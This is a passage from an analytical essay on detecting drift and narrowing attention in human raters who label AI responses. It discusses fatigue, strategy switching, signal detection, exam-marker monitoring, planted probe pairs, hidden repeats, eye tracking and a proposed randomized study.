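| Fatigue | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 65% | 57% |
| Side bias | 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 74% | 63% |
| Narrowing | 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 55% | 77% |

Fatigue and side bias each make the rater less consistent about both accuracy and length. Narrowing also makes her less consistent about accuracy, but it makes her more consistent about length, and it is the only one of the three that lowers the entropy. The entropy would still be 0.67 if her weight on length had stayed at 0.6 and the other two weights had each fallen to 0.1.

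Entropy can stay the same despite an important change in the rater's weights. If her weights on accuracy and length swapped places, the entropy would still be 0.96, but she would now care twice as much about length as about accuracy. An analyst therefore needs to look at the weights as well.

The same rater can also produce the developer's original figures without changing how she judges responses. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ in length and accuracy but cover the request equally well. She picks the longer response 86% of the time when it is also the accurate one, and 35% of the time when it isn't. If the longer response is the accurate one in half of the pairs, she picks it in 61% of all pairs. If a new policy raises that share to 80%, she picks the longer response in 76%.

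### Tired raters and changing strategies

Carelessness may shrink large weights by a greater proportion than small ones. If a rater guesses on a third of her comparisons and judges the rest as before, a weight of 0.6 appears to fall to about 0.39, and a weight of 3 to about 1.4. The large weight loses more than half its size and the small one about a third, so her attention seems to broaden.

Fatigue could, however, cause real narrowing for part of the day if a tired rater drops laborious checks first. Timing would help to distinguish this from a lasting habit. The weight she gives to accuracy should recover after a night's rest if she was only tired, but stay low if she has learned not to check.

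Response time is harder to interpret. In the kidney study, people whose answers and models were both unstable responded faster than those whose answers alone were unstable, which might suggest carelessness. But answers to repeated pairs were also somewhat less stable when people took longer, perhaps because they found those pairs difficult.

A rater might also alternate between careful and careless spells. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to data from 37 mice in the same wheel task. In the model, an animal has a few fixed sets of weights and sometimes switches between them. Most mice had an engaged strategy, in which the pattern largely determined their choices, and two biased strategies, in which they favoured the left or the right. A typical engaged spell lasted 24 trials, and a typical biased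 spell 12 or 13. One mouse was right 80% of the time overall, but 90% when engaged and about 60% otherwise.

The switching model predicted the choices of all 37 mice better than PsyTrack did. That doesn't rule out slow drift over a long campaign, because the researchers used only the first 90 trials of each session, after the mice had learned the task. They also tested 27 people who compared moving dots. A model with two or three strategies fitted 24 of them better than a model with random lapses. But most people's strategies differed mainly in which answer they favoured, so this is evidence of changing bias more than of changing attention.

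A rater's switching between strategies can look like gradual narrowing. Suppose a rater has a careful strategy, with weights of 2.0 on accuracy and 0.5 on length, and a quick one, with weights of 0 and 1.0. If she uses the quick strategy for 20% of her comparisons at first and 80% later, PsyTrack might show her weight on accuracy falling smoothly from roughly 1.6 to 0.4. But she could still judge carefully, and the developer could try to keep the labels from her careful periods instead of discarding all her labels after a certain date.

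An analyst can test which description fits better by hiding some of a rater's choices and seeing which model predicts them more accurately. In simulations by Ashwood and colleagues, this test identified data from a switching process. When the data came from a smoothly changing process, the two models did about equally well, so a tie would not show which process produced the rater's choices.

These experiments showed little sign of fatigue. In a second group of mice, performance usually improved after a slow start, and the researchers found no consistent decline towards the end of sessions. They note that the sessions may have ended before the mice grew tired.

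### When the standard moves

Some raters score or flag responses one at a time instead of comparing two. They have to decide how bad an error must be before it counts, and that cut-off can change.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies. In the first, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students, who then began to call purplish dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent. In other studies, people saw more of the neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

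By analogy, raters who flag errors may start to flag trivial ones as an AI model improves. But research on airport security and other searches has found the opposite: people miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction of the effect depended on feedback. They showed coloured dots to online workers and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, the 51 workers in the analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When they learned after each dot whether they had been right, they called fewer blue.

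Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they are saying "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. In a second experiment, which used shapes, people who started with feedback stayed cautious after it stopped. Raters who train with frequent feedback might similarly remain reluctant to flag errors for some time afterward.

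In both of these conditions, workers remained about as good at telling blue from purple as before. Signal detection theory separates this ability, d′, from the position of the cut-off, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a rater flags 80% of responses that contain an error and 20% of those that don't, which gives her a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. If the figures fall to 69% and 12%, she has become more cautious about flagging (c is 0.34), but her d′ barely changes, at 1.67. If she instead stops checking facts, she might flag only 50% of the responses with errors and still 20% of the others, which halves her d′ to 0.84.

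When a rater only picks the better of two responses, a stricter standard mostly cancels out because she applies it to both. It can still affect the labels if she is allowed to call a tie or if she rates how much better one response is.

### When the responses change

A new policy or a different mix of prompts can change the labels even if the raters stay the same. Movva and colleagues give an example from two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters were all told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 AI models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they refused to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and differed more in content. A rater who moved from one project to the other would have different features to judge by, regardless of what she cared about.

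An analyst who fits time-varying weights can distinguish a change in the responses from narrowing only if the coded features capture what changed. Suppose the analyst codes each response as containing a factual error or not, and a new policy makes subtler errors than the old one. The rater may check as carefully as before but catch fewer errors, so her estimated weight on accuracy falls. To tell this apart from narrowing, the analyst would also need to code how hard each error is to detect.

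The table lists the pattern each cause should leave in the records. Applying these patterns to raters is an inference, and more than one cause may be present.

| Cause | Trace in the model | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or carelessness | All weights shrink | Weights recover after a rest |
| Alternating strategies | Weights jump between a few fixed sets | A switching model predicts hidden choices better |
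| Moved standard | The cut-off for a score or flag moves, but d′ stays the same | Raters flag more, or fewer, of both good and bad responses |
| Side bias | The intercept moves | The rater favours one side in every kind of pair |
| New policy or prompts | The differences between responses change, but the weights don't | The labels change for all raters when the new responses arrive |
| Narrowing | Some weights fall relative to others | The change grows with a rater's experience and survives breaks |

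### Why agreement can stay high

Checking whether raters agree with each other, as employers often do, can miss narrowing completely. Suppose every rater in a campaign starts with the weights in the worked case and narrows in the same way. A third of the pairs differ only in accuracy, a third only in length, and in the rest one response is accurate and the other longer. Two raters judging the same pair agree 58% of the time before narrowing and 59% after, even though the rate at which they choose the accurate response over the longer one falls from 65% to 27%.

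Overall agreement barely changes because raters agree less about accuracy but more about length. An analyst could see both shifts by calculating agreement separately for each kind of pair. In pairs that differ only in accuracy, agreement falls from 64% to 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Psychologists who train people to record behaviour, for example in classrooms, call this problem consensual observer drift. Observers who work together gradually develop their own shared version of the definitions, so they keep agreeing with each other while their records depart from the original standard. Raters who discuss difficult cases or learn from the same reviewer could drift in the same way.

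Agreement scores may also depend on when someone checks. In a laboratory simulation, Taplin and Reid found that observers became much less reliable as soon as training ended and data collection began. Observers who received spot checks were more reliable on the days of the checks than just before or after. An employer who measures agreement only during announced reviews may therefore overestimate it for the rest of the campaign.

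Whether raters change at the same time is a useful clue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for these shared shifts and comparing their dates with those of new guidelines, model versions and vendor policies. Their plan for auditing preference data has not yet produced results from raters.

### How exam boards track their markers

Exam boards have a similar problem, because the same people may mark thousands of essays over days or weeks. One common approach uses a Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In its simplest form, the chance that a student passes a question is

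P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty − severity))

A student whose ability exceeds the question's difficulty by 1 has a 73% chance of passing with a marker whose severity is 0. If the marker's severity later rises to 0.5, the chance falls to 62%. The board looks for drift by estimating each marker's severity separately for different periods.

Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, extended this approach to several kinds of change, including differences between early and late marking and a marker's increasing use of the middle or the ends of the scale. In simulated data, their tests worked well for both of these when the effects were at least moderate. The tests were much worse at finding changes due to practice or fatigue, and detected more than half of them only when the effects were very large.

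Studies of real exams have found that markers drift. Myford's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* analysed marks from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take for college credit. Some markers became more or less accurate as the marking went on, and some changed how they used the scale. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (2001) estimated how severely markers graded a Californian exam over five periods and found that they drifted towards the average. Markers who converge would agree more and more, whether or not the average is a good standard.

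Severity is a single number, however, so it can't show what a marker is looking for. Suppose half the students argue well in short essays, and the other half argue badly in long ones. A marker who switches from rewarding argument to rewarding length still passes half the class, so her severity stays the same. The model might show that her marks no longer match those of other markers. But if all the markers have made the same switch, the model will estimate that the students who write long essays are the able ones.

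A related method, testing for differential rater functioning, comes closer to detecting narrowing. It checks whether a marker is harsher on some groups of students for reasons unrelated to their ability. For AI responses, an analyst could test whether a rater is harsher on short responses than on equally good long ones, and whether the gap grows over time. *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning* (Wind, 2023) notes that such methods may be less effective when each marker sees only some of the students. An annotation campaign in which most pairs go to only one rater each would make this problem worse.

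Many testing programmes also have markers rescore old answers, much as an employer might secretly repeat old comparisons. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) explains how this can make markers seem to have drifted when they haven't. In its example, an answer's second score is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whatever its first score was. If 90 of the 100 answers chosen for rescoring originally scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the markers seem to have become stricter. If only 20 of them originally scored 2, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and the markers seem to have become more lenient.

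An employer would make the same mistake by repeating only pairs in which the accurate response had won. If a rater consistently picks the accurate response 77% of the time, that response will have won all of these pairs originally but will win only 77% of the repeats. Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by comparing the new scores with second scores that markers gave to the same kind of answer during the original marking, so that chance would have affected both sets in the same way.

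### Limits of ordinary records

The features most likely to lose weight are also the hardest to track, because fewer pairs differ on them. Suppose a rater's weight on one feature falls by 1.0, and an analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall from comparisons made before and after it. If 80% of pairs differ on the feature, as they might for length, the analyst needs roughly 100 comparisons from each period. If only 5% differ, as might be true of false citations, the analyst needs about 1,600 from each, or four and a half weeks of work on either side of the change at 350 comparisons a week. Pooling raters would reduce the number needed from each rater but hide differences between them.

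Correlated features make the task harder. Keswani and colleagues drew most of their imaginary patients' features independently, so a patient with more children was no more likely to have waited longer for a kidney. The features of AI responses are rarely so independent. If the differences in length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.9, the analyst needs about five times as many comparisons to separate their weights.

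A feature that nobody coded can make a coded one seem important. Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy, with a weight of 1.2, and an analyst codes only length. At first, the longer response is the accurate one half the time, so her apparent weight on length is zero. When a new policy raises that share to 80%, her apparent weight rises to 0.67, though she still ignores length. Movva and colleagues likewise caution that the features they analyze predict people's choices but may not cause them.

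Employers also don't assign pairs at random. They may give trusted raters harder questions, or move everyone to a new subject halfway through a campaign. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend controlling for the topic of the prompt, the version of the model and any changes to the guidelines. If the drift then disappears, changes in the raters' own judgement are a less likely explanation. But the data available to researchers often don't include which tasks each rater did before, or for how long.

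Some datasets don't identify the rater. With only timestamps, an analyst can see that the weight on accuracy in the pooled ratings fell in March, but can't tell whether experienced raters stopped checking facts or new raters who never checked them joined the campaign.

An employer who hires raters in waves could compare groups with different amounts of experience. Suppose one group starts in January and another in March, and in April both judge similar pairs under the same guidelines. If the January group gives accuracy less weight, a new policy or guideline can't easily explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups. Experience with the task could explain it, but so could differences between the people hired, or the departure of careful raters from the January group. To rule out departures, the analyst could take the January raters who stayed and compare how much weight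 they gave accuracy early on and in April.

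## Testing raters with planted comparisons, eye tracking and interface records

An employer can learn little from ordinary records about whether raters notice a feature such as false citations, because few pairs differ on it. The employer can plant pairs that do, much as Reynolds showed his pigeons the shapes and colours separately. Since the employer knows which response in each planted pair has the error, it can check whether raters still notice such errors after months of work.

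### Probe pairs and conflict pairs

The simplest way to make a probe pair that differs only in accuracy is to copy an answer and change one date in the copy. But because the two answers are otherwise identical, a rater would notice the date immediately, and she might look it up even if she never checks dates in ordinary pairs.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built pairs that look more natural. They had an AI model write two separate answers to each of 100 factual questions, then changed one to three facts in one answer without altering its style. They also corrected any obvious mistakes in the other answer. In one pair, the answers differ on whether the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight or nine storeys.

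Three non-experts judged all the pairs. On average they called 18% ties, and they chose the unaltered answer in 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs. An employer should decide in advance how to count ties, because a rater who stops checking facts might call more ties instead of making more wrong choices.

The two answers in such a pair also differ in wording and length, so the employer should choose at random which one gets the error. The other differences then cancel out over many pairs.

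*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested features of style by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as how smooth the prose is, the model then rewrote each answer again to produce a new plain version, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, so an employer can't use AI judges to predict how raters will respond to such pairs.

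In a conflict pair, one response is stronger on a feature that raters favour, and the other is stronger on a feature they may be neglecting. Length is a sensible first choice for the favoured feature. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), responses one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more rating points, while lists and headings added 1.9 points. These effects varied with the type of request, so an employer should also check which features its raters favour in their first weeks.

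The table shows why a campaign needs both kinds of pair. The rater starts with a weight of 1.2 on accuracy and 0.6 on length. In one scenario her weight on accuracy falls to 0.2, and in the other her weight on length rises to 1.6.

| Planted pair | At the start | She stops checking facts | She grows fonder of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy differs: picks the accurate response | 77% | 55% | 77% |
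| Only length differs: picks the longer response | 65% | 65% | 83% |
| One accurate, the other longer: picks the accurate response | 65% | 40% | 40% |

The conflict pairs give the same result in both scenarios, but the rater's attention narrows only in the first. In the second, the probe pairs show that the rater still notices errors as often as before.

### How many probes, and when

Since raters may adapt within their first ten or twenty comparisons, planted pairs need to start on the first day. They should also appear at random points in a shift, so that tiredness affects pairs from early and late in the campaign equally.

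Each probe needs fresh content, because a rater who has already looked up a date may remember it. But if later probes are harder, scores will fall even if raters check just as carefully. The employer can prevent this by writing all the probes in advance and giving them to each rater in a different random order, so that a probe one rater sees in the first week may reach another in the tenth. However, these probes may look dated once a new policy starts writing the ordinary responses.

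Suppose an employer wants to detect a fall in correct choices from 80% to 65%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of probes needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.65, this is 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 independent probes early in the campaign and another 135 late. A fall to 75% would take about 1,090 in each period, and a fall to 50%, which is pure guessing, only about 36.

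At seven probes a week, one rater would need more than 19 weeks to complete the first 135, and her habits could change long before the employer had a baseline. Twenty raters would together complete 140 in the first week, but the employer would need somewhat more than 135 because probes judged by the same person aren't fully independent.

Pooling raters in this way saves time, but it hides who has changed. The average could fall from 80% to 65% because every rater got slightly worse, or because half of them started guessing while the rest stayed the same. A reminder to everyone might suit the first case, but in the second the employer would need to find the raters who are guessing. As with ordinary records, the early and late scores should come from the same raters.

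### Hidden repeats

A cheaper check is to show a rater an old pair again without telling her. This works well for exposing careless scoring. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats to look for drift. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, or said they were unsure. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other to 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, which looks more like noise than drift.

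In the same study, the second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Each repeat was in the same batch as its original, so the repeats could not have detected a change between batches. To detect slow drift, an employer would have to wait weeks before repeating a pair.

The share of sentences the first annotator found annoying barely moved, from 11.5% in the first batch to 11.6% in the second, but the kinds of sentence may have changed. "We" was the subject of 17% of the annoying sentences in the first batch and 41% in the second. Among the sentences the annotator accepted, the figure stayed at 12% or 13%. This resembles a change in decision weight that does not show up in the overall rate. But it is one of about 640 patterns the researchers tested, and the annotator labelled the second batch after the team had analysed the first.

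A rater may give most repeated pairs the same label even if her attention has narrowed completely. Suppose she always picks the more accurate response at first and the longer one later. If the longer response is also the more accurate one in 90% of the repeated pairs, she will give the same label to 90% of them. A rater whose judgement never changes, but who departs from her usual choice 5% of the time, would also repeat about 90% of her labels. If the employer repeats only pairs that were first labelled after the change, the rater whose attention narrowed will be perfectly consistent.

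An employer can learn more by looking at how the labels changed. If the rater was careless, her changes should go in both directions. If she has narrowed her attention to length, they should mostly go from the accurate response to the longer one. But a rater who remembers looking up a fact may label the repeated comparison correctly without checking anything.

### What filtering by consistency shows

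Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but this does not show drift because their measure of consistency did not compare scores over time. The raters had scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests, on a scale up to 100. For each rater, the researchers compared how widely the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they varied across random sets of the same rater's scores.

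A rater who gives one privacy request a 10 and another a 90 looks inconsistent by this measure, even if the second request is far more harmful. A rater who now attends only to the topic and scores every privacy request about the same would look highly consistent. Filtering raters by this measure could therefore keep those whose attention has narrowed and remove those who still read the details.

The more consistent half of raters judged more strictly, scoring requests as about 13 points more harmful on average. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

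### Eye tracking

Probes show whether a rater caught an error, but not whether she read the sentence containing it. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people as they judged AI responses. Each person judged responses to 30 prompts and could skip up to 15 others they felt unqualified to assess. They read and rated two responses one after the other, then chose between them. The responses averaged 58 words.

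The participants' eyes rested on only about half of the words. People reading normally skip many short or predictable words, so this doesn't mean the participants were careless. They spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones, even though the preferred responses had longer words, which usually take more time to read.

However, the "preferred" and "rejected" labels came with the dataset rather than from the participants, so the result doesn't link what each person looked at to what that person chose. The researchers also didn't compare responses read early with those read late. They have published the data, so others could check whether people skipped more words by the thirtieth prompt, although that is still very early in a campaign.

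Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also tested a program that predicts gaze from the text alone, which would be much cheaper than tracking eyes in a laboratory. Such a program can't detect narrowing, because its prediction for a given response would be the same on a rater's first day and her hundredth. An employer could instead bring a sample of raters into a laboratory in the first month and again in the fourth, but people who know a camera is tracking their eyes may read more carefully than usual.

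How long a rater looks at a feature doesn't always show how much it affects her judgment. In the experiment by McColeman and colleagues, students kept looking at a feature that no longer affected their answers. A doctor, by contrast, might spot a dangerous dose at a glance and spend the rest of her time on other parts of the response.

### Scrolling, sources and time

An annotation website can record how far a rater scrolls, which sources she opens and how long each response is on her screen. These records are most useful for showing what she did not read. At 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word responses takes four minutes, so a rater who decides in 40 seconds has not read both in full. If she never scrolls to the end of a response, she can't have read its last paragraph. But a rater who spends ten minutes on a pair may have been away from her screen for much of that time.

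Opened sources are the most informative of these traces, because a rater can rarely judge a citation without opening it. Combined with probe pairs, they can help separate a change in attention from a change in preference. Suppose two raters judge probe pairs in which one response has a false citation, and both pick the other response 60% of the time. The first opens the source in one pair out of four. She picks correctly in 90% of those pairs and guesses in the rest:

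0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60

The second rater opens the source every time but picks correctly in only 60% of pairs. The two raters can't be told apart by their labels, but the records show that the first seldom checks the source. The second does check, so she either doesn't mind false citations much or has trouble recognising them.

These records can mislead too. A rater may look up a source on her phone, which the website doesn't record. And if her employer rewards scrolling and opening sources, she can scroll and click without reading. The records are more trustworthy if the employer uses them only to study the campaign as a whole, and never to decide individual raters' pay or dismissal.

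### When raters recognise the checks

All of these tests can fail if raters learn to recognise the planted pairs. A rater might notice that the planted answers come from an older model, or that they are always about famous buildings. She could then check facts only in those pairs, and her scores on them would stay high while her labels on ordinary pairs came to reflect fewer qualities of the answers. Observers in Taplin and Reid's simulation similarly recorded more reliably on the days of spot checks.

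Nobody appears to have measured how often raters of AI responses recognise planted pairs. An employer could find out by mixing planted pairs with ordinary ones and asking a few experienced raters to pick them out. If the raters do better than chance, the planted pairs need rewriting. A rater who spends much longer on planted pairs than on ordinary ones of the same length may also have recognised them.

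Easy checks have a different weakness, which is that people can pass them even as their work gets worse. In the data used by Mou and colleagues, half of the photograph sorters whose work got worse still passed such checks.

Checks can also change what they are supposed to measure. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which workers see gold items, which the paper calls training data, during initial training and occasionally afterwards. Appen, which runs an annotation platform, advises customers to write down the reason for each correct answer, for use when a worker gets one wrong. Teaching raters this way is useful, but it makes gold items a poor test of what raters would attend to without them.

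An employer therefore needs two separate sets of planted pairs. Gold items come with a verdict and a reason, to teach the rater. Probes come with no verdict and don't affect pay. But a rater who finds a planted error still learns that some comparisons contain errors. If 14 of her 350 weekly comparisons contain a planted error, and few of the others contain any errors, the probes may keep her checking. The employer would then conclude that attention doesn't narrow, when it might have narrowed without the probes.

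### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would assign raters to different kinds of feedback at random and follow them for months. The numbers here are one possible version. The researchers would recruit 300 raters for 12 weeks, all working from the same guidelines on the same kinds of prompt, and divide them into five groups of 60:

- no feedback
- occasional gold items
- frequent review with reasons
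- a bonus for agreeing with other raters
- no feedback, and no planted pairs between the first day and the seventh week

Everyone else would judge 21 planted pairs a week: seven that differ only in accuracy, seven that differ only in length, and seven that set accuracy against length. Feedback would begin on the second day, after these raters had all judged some planted pairs without it. Comparing the two groups that receive no feedback would show whether the planted pairs themselves had kept raters checking.

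For the first eight weeks, factual errors would be rare in the ordinary pairs, and the better response would usually be the one that covered the request better. From the ninth week, the responses would come from a model that makes frequent, subtle errors, so accuracy would usually determine which was better. Half of each group would receive a written notice of the change. Also in the ninth week, 60 new raters would join, spread evenly across the first four kinds of feedback, and half of them would receive the same notice.

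The main measure would be the change in each rater's score on the accuracy probes from weeks 1 and 2 to weeks 7 and 8. Each score would be noisy because it would be based on only 14 probes. Even so, if the standard deviation of raters' true changes is 15 points, groups of 60 would have an 80% chance of revealing a difference of about 11 points between two kinds of feedback. The researchers would also have to report who left each group and what their scores had been, in case one kind of feedback drove careful raters away.

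If scores on the accuracy probes stayed level in every group, including the one that saw few planted pairs, that would be evidence against the narrowing hypothesis, at least for campaigns of this length. If scores fell by the same amount in every group, the more likely cause would be raters saving effort, rather than anything they learned from verdicts. If scores fell mainly in the group with the agreement bonus, the employer could change the bonus.

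Ratings from the weeks after the change would show whether the narrowing did lasting harm. If experienced raters caught the new errors as quickly as the newcomers did, they had probably just stopped checking something that seldom mattered. If they took longer, despite knowing the task better, that would be the first direct evidence of learned inattention in people who rate AI responses. Results from the raters who received the notice would show whether telling people about the change is enough to overcome the inattention.

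At the union survey's median pay and hours, the raters would cost about $1.7 million and produce about 1.3 million labels. A developer running a campaign of this size would pay most of that anyway. The extra cost would be for writing the planted pairs and running the different kinds of feedback side by side.
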